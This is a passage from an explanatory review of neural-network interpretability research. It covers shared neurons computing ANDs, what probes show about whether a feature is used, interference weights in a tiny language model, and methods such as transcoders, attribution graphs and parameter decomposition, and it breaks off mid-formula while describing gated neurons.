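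Lack of space doesn't explain why this network is dense. With 4,950 neurons, it could compute each AND with its own neuron, without errors, but Newgas found the same dense solution at that size.

Newgas suggests two reasons. The first is that averaging over more neurons reduces noise. An approximate calculation gives a readout variance proportional to s²/d in the dense network and to s/(√d log² m) in the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, so the dense network is more accurate when s is small compared with √d/log² m. This comparison applies only to very large networks. At the size Newgas trained, the recommended connection probability for the sparse construction is about 0.67, so it would not be sparse either.

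The second reason is that Newgas trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Reading an AND from one neuron with a weight of 1 adds 1 to this penalty, while averaging 25 neurons with weights of 1/25 adds only 0.04. The penalty therefore favors spreading a computation over many neurons, even when there are plenty of them. This is probably why the network stayed dense at 4,950 neurons, where a noise-free solution was available.

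Newgas also froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the readouts, which showed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights instead improved the loss only by a constant factor. In the frozen network, the incoming weights can't contain information about the task, because training never changed them. Each neuron's firing condition was therefore set at random, and its role comes entirely from the readouts.

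### Sparse and dense sharing

The network trained on the fourth power and the universal AND network both share neurons, but they call for different kinds of explanation.

| | Fourth-power network | Universal AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 | 1,000 |
| Functions computed | 100 | 4,950 |
| Neurons that mainly produce one output | 5 to 7 | nearly all 1,000 |
| Outputs that one neuron mainly serves | 10 to 12 | all 4,950 |
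| Shortest useful account of a neuron | a list of its features | a rule for the whole layer and the signs of the neuron's weights |

In the sparse network, we could explain a neuron by naming its features and checking that the outputs depend on it for those features. This takes more work than explaining a neuron with a single meaning, but the approach is the same. In the dense network, each neuron contributes a little to every output, so it would be a mistake to look for a few outputs that define its role. Newgas points out that dense solutions also challenge the common assumption that a circuit is a small subset of a network's connections.

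The two networks differ in task, loss, biases and weight decay, so we can't tell which of these differences makes one sparse and the other dense. Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, since Newgas used it too. But Newgas gave equal total weight to ANDs with both features present, one present and neither present. With three features present, there are 3 ANDs of the first kind, 291 of the second and 4,656 of the third. An error on an AND with neither feature present therefore counts only about 1/1,550 as much as an error on a true one. Many small errors on false outputs then add little to the loss, much as they do with the fourth power.

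Language models learn to assign probabilities to the next token, rather than training on either of these losses. Gibson's network does the same for its small set of tokens, so its loss is the closest to theirs. But Gibson's task is artificial, and one similar loss is not enough to predict whether a language model's neurons share work sparsely, densely or hardly at all.

The architectures leave just as many questions unanswered. All of these networks compute with a single layer of neurons, and most receive each feature on its own input coordinate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether sharing would still arise with several layers, and whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear. In such a network, the readers would themselves be shared neurons. Researchers knew what the readers in the small networks were for before they looked at any neuron, because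 the task specifies what each output should compute. In the middle of a language model, they would first have to work out what the readers are for.

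## Is a feature that can be read from a layer also used?

To find out what is in a layer of a language model, researchers often start by fitting a probe to examples. A probe is a readout vector that predicts a chosen feature from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that later parts of the network could extract the feature, but not that any of them do. A layer may have far more features that can be read than features that the network uses.

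### Every AND is readable from a random layer

The clearest example is an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with no biases and with incoming weights drawn at random from a normal distribution almost certainly makes the AND of every pair of features readable. For a fixed number of present features, the layer needs a width of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as the layer they designed for the task.

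We can read "A and B" using only the signs of each neuron's weights on A and B. We give a neuron a positive readout weight if the two signs match and a negative one of the same size if they differ. About half of the neurons have matching signs and half have differing signs, so the readout compares the average outputs of these two groups. The table gives these averages for input weights with a standard deviation of 1.

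| Features present | Average output, matching signs | Average output, different signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

When A and B are both present, matching weights add up and opposite weights partly cancel, so the totals in the matching group are further from zero. The ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, which leaves this group with the higher average output. Multiplying the difference between the two groups' averages by about 2.1 gives a reading of 1.

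When B is absent, a neuron's weight on B has no effect on its output. The sign of that weight still determines the neuron's group, but it is random and unrelated to how active the neuron is. Active neurons are therefore about equally common in both groups, and the difference between the groups averages zero. The remaining random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

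By this calculation, a reading that should be 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the random layer with 10,000 neurons and three features present. This makes it about as accurate as the designed layer of the same size, where the standard deviation was about 0.06.

The difference between the groups depends on how many features are present. If we scale the readout for two features, a true AND reads as 0.72 when three features are present and 0.36 when ten are. Hänni and colleagues therefore assume in their full proof that all input vectors have nearly the same length. When they drop this assumption, they add two layers in front to equalize the lengths.

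Every neuron in the random layer helps to read the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, a list of what is readable would give each neuron 499,500 roles, even though no later part of any network reads from the layer. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept. They give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. Some of the features they find may also be unused.

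### XORs of unrelated features

A trained language model also had readable features with no obvious use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. XOR is a stricter test than AND because no weighted sum of the two features can separate the true cases from the false ones. The sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can't both be higher than those for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

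The test used about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, as in "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks put "Alice:" before half the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. The probes read the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, at the final period of each statement. They identified the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with near-perfect accuracy. Every other XOR that Marks tried gave a similar result, including the XOR of "contains the word true" and "contains the word banana".

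Some XORs are useful for a model to compute. For a statement that a city is or is not in a country, XORing whether the statement is true with whether it contains "not" gives whether the city is in the country. It is much harder to think of a use for the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

The XOR could be a by-product of other computations. x XOR y equals x + y − 2(x AND y), so if x and y can be read exactly from a layer, and their AND to within ε, then their XOR can be read to within 2ε. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B, since even random weights make ANDs readable.

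To test whether XORs arise by chance, Marks had already shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices and fitted new probes. The results led Marks to reject this explanation. But the shuffled model differs from the random layer in the theorem, which receives every feature at full strength and has a readout that comes directly from the weights. In the shuffled model, the information about "Alice" had to pass through many layers of scrambled weights to reach the final period, and the probe had to learn 5,120 readout weights from about 2,400 examples. One reply to the post reported that random ReLU layers do make XORs readable if the input carries each feature redundantly.

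Marks thought the most likely explanation was that the XORs are also by-products, but of useful computation. A model might compute "this is Michael Jordan" as the AND of the first and last names, and a probe could combine that AND with the two names to get their XOR. For an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not", the model may have many useful features that each correlate slightly with the pair's AND, and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks still found it surprising that this would give near-perfect accuracy.

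A third possibility is that early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet determined which ones later layers will use. The XORs would then be useful as a group, even if later layers didn't use most of them. The experiments used only probes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how general the finding is. Another researcher tried to replicate it on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes identified each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but they identified the XOR of the two with at most 75%. If all four combinations of the features are equally common, a probe can reach 75% even when the layer doesn't represent the XOR, by detecting "x or y", which is wrong only when both are present. So only accuracy above 75% is evidence that the layer contains a nonlinear combination of the two features.

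If XORs were as prominent as the features they combine, probes would also generalize much worse than they do. Suppose we train a probe for x on examples that all lack y. On these examples, x and "x XOR y" are identical, so the probe would rely on both equally. On new examples that all have y, the XOR is the opposite of x, so the two signals would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%. In Marks's experiments, a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements. This suggests that the XOR directions carry much less variation than the basic ones, as we would expect of by-products. However, a model can still use a weak signal.

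The number of dimensions in a layer also limits how much can be read from it. Another reply to the post showed that making the XOR of every subset of n features separable on all inputs takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, this is impossible for 25 or more features.

The small network that Newgas trained on universal AND makes the XOR of x and y ("exactly one of x and y") readable but doesn't use it. All of the network's outputs are ANDs, so none of them extracts the XOR.

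### Connections that serve no purpose

The features discussed so far could be read from a layer but may not have been used by any later part of the network. The opposite problem arises when a feature is strongly connected to a later part of the network but the connection does nothing useful.

The overlap between a feature's direction and a reader's readout vector, called a virtual weight, determines how strongly the feature affects the reader. When many features pass through a space with fewer dimensions, most virtual weights are nonzero, even those between unrelated features and readers. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the network are called interference weights.

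Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then estimates each one. Of the 10,000 virtual weights from features to outputs, only the 100 that connect a feature to its own output are useful. The other 9,900 are interference. If all the directions had length 1, the interference weights would have a typical size of at least 0.2, compared with 1 for the useful weights.

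In this network, the useful weights stand out by their size. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

A second network had a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful connections of many strengths. This time the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. This is closer to what Anthropic's researchers had seen in a small language model.

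One way to define interference is to compare each virtual weight with the weight that an ideal network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Another is to remove the virtual weight and see whether the loss gets worse. The two can disagree, and both take a great deal of computation on a large model. Olah and colleagues also tried scores that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These scores were better at finding the weights that account for most of the benefit than at finding every useful weight. The researchers describe all of this as preliminary.

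Interference weights are still real connections, so we can't ignore them if we want to predict everything a network does, including how it fails on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that make a network fail.

### Measuring the weights of a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*) applied the loss test to a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model has one layer, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. All its paths pass through a shared space of 256 dimensions.

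The researchers replaced the neurons with a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the neurons' combined output using features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated the virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that act through attention. There were 331 million of these weights, over 100 times the number of original parameters.

They gave each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that raises the score of one output token, this is

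½ w² × the average of a² p(1 − p),

where a is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight therefore has little effect if the token is very unlikely whenever the source is active. The second score, helpfulness, is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, and it is negative for a harmful weight.

For example, suppose a token has a weight of 2 in favor of a certain next token. If the model gives that next token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a different one follows, removing the weight lowers the loss by only about 0.0001. If the probability is 1/2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.57 when a different token follows and raises it by 1.43 when the favored token does. So the same weight can be irrelevant, harmful or helpful, depending on the other influences on the prediction and on which token follows.

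In one real example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after reading "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths nearly always outweigh it, but whenever it does change the predictions, it makes them worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The weights to "T" and the correct "E" rank highest by effectiveness. Someone who looked only at the largest weight would wrongly conclude that the model uses "IN" to predict "utions".

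Large weights are sometimes informative. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favor the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which improves the model's predictions.

Another feature is active mainly on newlines in computer code, although its largest positive weights from the input come from positions in the text. Those weights are almost irrelevant because position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a roughly constant amount. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens matter more, because they keep the feature from becoming active on those tokens. As with a shared neuron, a single contribution can be misleading until we know what else is added to it.

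The scores only partly separate useful weights from interference. In a sample spanning the range of effectiveness, the most effective weights were all helpful, but those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it much more.

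To estimate how many weights are helpful, Turner and colleagues measured 7,765 randomly sampled weights over a billion tokens. About 48% had a positive average helpfulness, which is close to chance, so the count is little evidence of how many weights have a purpose. The sizes are more informative, because the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, and about 14% provide 99%.

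Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, so removing interference doesn't make this model simple enough to read directly. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would leave fewer important connections, since some of their transcoder's features still have several meanings.

The study has other limits. The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The transcoder only approximates the neurons, and the researchers added its error back without scoring it. They measured helpfulness by removing one weight at a time, so the scores don't show how weights act together. But the "utions" example connects an input token directly to an output token, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder.

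### What shows that a reader uses a feature?

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature. The lowest is that the information is present in a layer, and the highest is that an explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. For the narrower question of whether a reader uses a feature, the evidence so far falls into five types.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
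|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the feature | A reader could extract it | Whether any reader does |
| A large weight connects the feature to a reader | The feature pushes the reader strongly when present | Whether the push ever matters |
| The feature and the reader are active together | The connection acts on real inputs | Whether it changes the result |
| Changing the feature changes the reader | The feature has a causal effect | Whether the effect is interference |
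| Removing the connection raises the loss | The connection helps on this data | Which computation it helps |

A failed probe doesn't rule out that a feature is used, either. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature whose value it can't recover accurately.

Checking whether two features are ever active together can reveal some unused connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active at the same time across millions of tokens. But this test can miss connections that work by inhibition. In the newline example, whitespace tokens keep the feature off, so the two are rarely active together because the connection works. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated what each feature would have done without the weight, even when the feature was off.

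Interventions are more direct, but a small response may come from interference. In the designed layer with 10,000 neurons, adding 1 to the output of each of the 25 neurons that supply "A and B" raises a reader of "A and B" by 1. It also raises a reader of "A and C" by about 0.05, because the two readers typically share one or two neurons, even though "A and B" is irrelevant to the second reader. The size of the effect therefore matters, as does how it compares with the effect of changing other groups of neurons. An intervention can also push a layer into a state that no real input produces, and a reader may then respond in a way it never does in normal use.

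A change in loss shows whether a connection matters, but only on average and only for the data tested. A connection that helps on rare inputs can look useless if the sample contains none of them. A connection can also look unimportant if many others contribute to the same computation, just as a single shared neuron can.

The best evidence that a reader uses "A and B" would therefore combine several of these tests on real inputs. If A is present without B, raising the 25 neurons should make the reader respond as if B were present too. If both are present, silencing them should make the reader respond as if A or B were missing, and the model's predictions should get worse where the AND matters. Changing other groups of 25 equally active neurons should have much smaller effects.

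## Which methods show what later parts of a network take from a neuron?

To test whether a reader uses "A and B", researchers must already know which neurons supply it. Finding candidate neurons in a trained model is hard because most readers are themselves shared neurons.

### Readers are shared neurons too

A neuron in the next layer that adds the readings for "A and B" and "A and C" could equally be reading a single feature, roughly "A together with B or C". The better description depends on how later layers use that neuron's output. So to say what it takes from N, the neuron ReLU(A + B + C − 1), we first need to know the features of its own layer, which depend in turn on how later layers use them.

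*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* suggests writing the weights between two layers as a product W = CD. The matrix D reads each feature from the earlier layer, and C writes it onto the neurons that need it. The circularity shows up here as an ambiguity, because for any invertible matrix M,

W = CD = (CM⁻¹)(MD),

so the same weights fit many different lists of features. Adler and colleagues propose to start at the input, where we know the features, and work forward one layer at a time. So far they have tried this only on networks with a single hidden layer, with either an extra embedding layer in front or several outputs.

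Other methods start from the output, or try to find the features of all layers at once.

### Describing a neuron by what it promotes

Each number in a language model's output is the score of one token, so its meaning is known. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that use these scores to describe a neuron. VocabProj normalizes the neuron's outgoing weights and multiplies them by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token. It uses no input text, so the result is the same for all inputs. TokenChange sets the neuron to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most on average, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. In both methods, another language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

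The usual method describes a neuron or feature by the inputs that activate it most. This description can differ a lot from one based on the words it promotes. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions with two tests. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron and two others, one at a time, while the model containing them wrote text. A judge had to pick which of the three texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

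On 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 74% for TokenChange and 71% for VocabProj. The order usually reversed on the output test. For example, on features that sparse autoencoders found in the space shared by the layers of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj passed 56.5% of the time, TokenChange 54.9%, and descriptions from activating examples 49.2%. Combining descriptions from activating examples with output-based ones improved both scores. But for neurons and for features found in the outputs of neuron layers, even the best combinations passed the output test only about half the time.

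The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description added a different aspect or was more general. Knowing what activates a feature is therefore often not enough to know its full effect, although this sample contained no individual neurons.

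Suppose each of N's three readers is the score of a different token. VocabProj would find all three tokens, each with a weight of 1/n. This information isn't in N's incoming weights. But in the network that reads only "A and B", VocabProj would find one token with a weight of 1/n. It wouldn't show which pair that token's score depends on, because it doesn't include the other neurons in the average.

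Another problem with TokenChange is that it would greatly exaggerate N's effect on the readings. With n = 5, setting N to 10 adds 2 to each of the three readings, even when none of the features is present, whereas N never adds more than 0.4 on real inputs. The test would still show which readers N can affect.

VocabProj avoids the circularity by relating a neuron directly to the network's output, but this leaves out the layers in between that use what the neuron writes. Its descriptions of effects are therefore worse in early layers, where a neuron's output still has to pass through many others. Both methods also work less well for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position.

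### Replacing the neurons with sparse units

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, start from the problem that interpretable features usually combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a computation through all of them gives a circuit too large to understand. A transcoder, the kind of approximation that Turner and colleagues used for their tiny language model, replaces the neurons with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any one input. Unit i has an activation

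zᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and adds zᵢ(x) times a fixed vector dᵢ to the layer's output.

If a later layer has a transcoder too, the direct effect of unit i on a later unit j is

zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The first factor depends on the input. The second is a virtual weight, so it is the same for all inputs and can also be interference. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

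This method avoids the circularity by giving every layer new units at once. The later parts of the network that use a unit's output are then new units too, and researchers hope that each has one meaning because few are active at a time. The drawback is that the original neurons no longer appear in the explanation.

With n = 5, the layer gives readings of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three pairs when only A and B are present. One transcoder unit, ReLU(A + B − 1), can reproduce this by adding those amounts to the readings. With similar units for the other two pairs, the transcoder matches the layer except when all three features are present, when it gives 1.4 for each pair instead of 1.2. Adding a copy of N as a fourth unit would remove this error, but then every pair would activate two units instead of one. If A, B and C rarely occur together, sparse training would therefore favor the three-unit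 version, which has no copy of N.

The three units correctly identify the pairs, but none of them corresponds to N. Their output vectors include both N's share of the correct reading and the errors it causes, but don't show either separately. To relate the units to N, we could run the transcoder and the original layer on the same inputs and see which units are active when N is. In the network that reads all three pairs, a unit for one of the pairs would be active whenever N was. In the network that reads only "A and B", a sparse transcoder might keep only the unit for that pair and leave an error of 0.2 on the others. No unit would then be active when N responds to A and C, which would suggest that this response is interference.

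This works only if the difference shows in the layer's output. A standard transcoder is trained to match all of that output, including anything later layers don't use. If the layer outputs all three ANDs and later layers use only one, the transcoder would still have units for all three.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution graph for a chosen prompt using cross-layer transcoders, whose units read the input of one layer and help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the software package *circuit-tracer*, the graph gives the direct effect of every active unit and input token on every other unit and on the output scores. It also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

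*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two ways to run a model with transcoders. A full replacement model uses the transcoders' predictions in every layer, while a local one also adds back their errors so that each layer's output stays the same as in the original. The local model therefore matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but partly because of error terms that nobody has explained.

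Attention heads also read a neuron's output, but this method captures only part of how they use it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the replacement model as having frozen attention patterns, meaning that each head attends to the same positions as in the original run. If a head uses "A and B" to choose where to attend, the graph won't show it.

Adler and colleagues object that such circuits show which features influence others on a specific input, but not how the features depend on each other across all inputs. They argue that the circuits also leave out the function that produces this dependence and the mechanism that computes it.

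One common way to measure influence multiplies the value of a source by the rate at which the target changes with it. When A and B are present, each has an influence of 1 on N. Each would also have an influence of 1 on ReLU(A + B + C), a neuron with no bias that fires when any of the three features is present. A graph of these influences on this input therefore doesn't show whether the neuron computes "at least two" or "at least one".

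The objection applies less to the transcoder itself. Its thresholds and virtual weights are the same for every input, so researchers can inspect them to find the function a unit computes. But the unit is part of the replacement, and the original network may compute its output differently.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that cross-layer transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations in a small true-or-false model whose real computation was known. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. For example, suppose one layer computes "A and B" and the next combines the result with C. A cross-layer transcoder could compute "A and B and C" with a single unit in the first layer and write the result directly to the output of the second. This would need fewer active units but hide the second layer's use of "A and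 B". The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behavior of a language model.

Good scores don't rule out such problems. Shi and colleagues report that when they trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could hardly move from their random starting points, these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

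### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition keeps the original neurons and splits the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Given a trained network and example inputs, it produces components that each have the same shape as the network's full list of weights. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions: they add up to the original weights, only a few are needed on any input, and each is simple, meaning its weight matrices have low rank. On each input, the method estimates which components affect the output most, keeps a preset number of them, and trains these to reproduce the output on their own.

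Braun and colleagues tested it on the earlier network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. They measured a neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying its weight from the function's input by its weight to the function's output. For each function, the method found a component that used much the same neurons as the original network, although some components also covered part of a second function. Although the network's inputs are mixed, its functions still share neurons, so it can test whether a method separates them. The contribution measure wouldn't work for N, because no output belongs to A, B or C alone.

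This version needed a lot of memory and computation because every component is as large as the network, and it depended on choosing the right number of components to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. A learned function gives each of these parts an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method multiplies each part by a random number between its g and 1, and the network's output should stay the same. A part with an importance of 0 can therefore have any strength from zero to full, in any combination with other unimportant parts. Two parts that cancel each other's effects both count as important, because removing only one of them would change the output.

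This method split the same network's incoming weights into 100 parts, one for each function. But it left the outgoing weights as a single block of rank 50, in which many parts were active even when only one input was present. The earlier method had also split the outgoing weights by function, but the researchers now consider that split a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep.

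The difference between the two sets of weights probably comes from what each receives. An absent feature is zero, so the method can remove its incoming weights without changing the output. The outgoing weights receive the activations of 50 shared neurons, so every readout picks up interference, and removing one changes the output even when its own function isn't in use. In this network, a neuron's incoming weights therefore belong to separate features, but the method doesn't split its outgoing weights into separate readouts.

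### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides trying random strengths for the unimportant parts, this version searches for the strengths that damage the output most and trains the parts to withstand them. It split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 parts that the model uses at least occasionally, of which an average of 205 are important at any one position in the text.

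The split is far from perfect. Keeping only the important parts raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about where the original model was after 12% of its training. When each method is trained in its standard way, this one preserves more of the model's performance than transcoders do with the same number of active parts, but it no longer has a clear lead when the training objectives match.

With parameter decomposition, the number of readers we find depends much less on a setting the researcher chooses than it does with transcoders. When the researchers gave transcoders more units, the number in use grew almost in proportion, because the larger transcoders split features into narrower ones. When they made eight times as many parts available in parameter decomposition, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

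After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers used two methods to find the parts of the model that produce this prediction. One method required the result to hold even under damaging changes to the other parts. The table shows the probability of "her" when they kept each set of parts and changed the rest.

| Parts kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at damaging strengths |
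|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Of the six parts, four carry information about "princess" forward through attention, and two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. Together they are enough to produce "her", but they don't include whatever suppresses competing predictions. A search for the parts that are enough to produce an answer can miss parts that stop other answers, like the neurons that prevent false answers in small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't worked out what all 150 parts do.

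Each part of the weights leading out of a layer of neurons has one weight per neuron, so it is a candidate readout vector. The method also distinguishes whether a part is active from whether it is important, which descriptions of neurons often mix. A part is active when the incoming activity matches the direction it reads, and important when removing it could change the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect superposition to make parts active more often than they are important. A list of the inputs on which a part is important therefore describes its role better than a list of the inputs that activate it.

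### What the split would show about N

Suppose the decomposition works perfectly and splits the incoming weights into one part for each input feature. In the network that reads only "A and B", with n = 5 and a reader that rounds at 1/2, the part for A is important only when B is also present, because otherwise the reader gives 0 with or without that part. The part for C is never important, because C can raise the reading from 0 to 0.2 or from 1 to 1.2 but never across 1/2. In the network that reads only "A and C", the part for B is never important. The method can therefore distinguish these two networks, even though N has the same incoming and outgoing weights in both.

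The method is less reliable about N's own contribution. The other four neurons already give a reading of 0.8, which rounds to 1, so the method could leave N out of the readout vector for "A and B" and put N's outgoing weight in a part that is never important. The training conditions don't clearly favor either including N or leaving it out.

A different ambiguity arises if a reader uses N alone. When A, B and C are all present, we can remove any one of their parts without changing the answer, but not two. We must therefore count at least two parts as important, but the choice of which two is arbitrary.

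Parameter decomposition avoids the circularity by splitting all the layers together and judging the parts by the model's final output, so nobody has to identify the later layers' features first. But it needs a learned estimate of how important each part is on each input, and the estimate can be wrong. In the language model, a 20-step search for damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant parts changed the predictions moderately, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so these parts can still change the output drastically.

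The parts also don't explain the nonlinear step. N computes something new only because the contributions of A and B are added together in the same ReLU, with a bias of −1. The first two versions of the method don't split biases, and treat them as a component that is always active. A list of important parts would include the weights from A and B, but not the rule that N fires only when at least two features are present.

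Bushnaq and colleagues traced the links between parts with attribution graphs, but they acknowledge that such a graph can't compute the model's output without the model itself. Adler and colleagues' objection therefore applies to these graphs as well.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often two incoming parts are important together and have large weights on the same neurons, to see how complicated the missing step might be. In the first layer, most pairs interacted little. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions. The researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much any interaction affects the output. They argue that training should discourage interactions between unrelated computations, because these would cause errors. But where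 neurons compute ANDs, the interactions are the computation, so explaining such a neuron means working out what its incoming parts produce together.

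## Can the neurons of language models be explained one at a time after all?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders became popular because many researchers had concluded that the neurons of language models are too polysemantic to study directly. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued instead that most neurons in modern language models have one or a few main roles, and that we can find these roles by looking at more than the inputs that activate a neuron.

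### The older evidence for shared neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could each read only a few neurons. Some of the features were word pairs such as "social security", which a model has to treat differently from the two words on their own. Recognizing such a pair takes an AND of the previous word and the current one. In early layers, single neurons that responded to a pair also responded to many unrelated phrases, but a small group of these neurons together identified the pair much better. Universal AND would produce this pattern. In middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad property of the text, such as being in French.

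The evidence about word pairs came from probes, so it doesn't show that any later layer combines the neurons in this way.

Other results from 2023 were discouraging too. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Anthropic's researchers rated neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata also started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

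### Were the classic examples misread?

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, presents the October 2026 essay as an informal working hypothesis. It begins with the circuit that introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image model, where a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the dog neurons stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and attributes the circuit to ordinary generalization and composition. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

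This argument applies the claim about a neuron's role, since only the readers can show whether the dog neurons store the car.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable, and the layer appeared to be full of arbitrary mixtures of features. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In this case, the original architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, caused most of the difficulty in interpreting them.

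Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered coarser categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have several neurons for specific kinds. If networks dealt with a shortage of neurons through superposition, we would expect the smaller ones to put more unrelated features on each neuron instead. This comparison is more informative than a count of interpretable neurons, because the two accounts predict different results. But a network that sorts photographs may need far fewer features than one that predicts text, so language models could still behave differently.

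For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Like most recent models, it uses gated neurons instead of ReLU neurons. A gated neuron has two lists of incoming weights, g and u, and its activation is

a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

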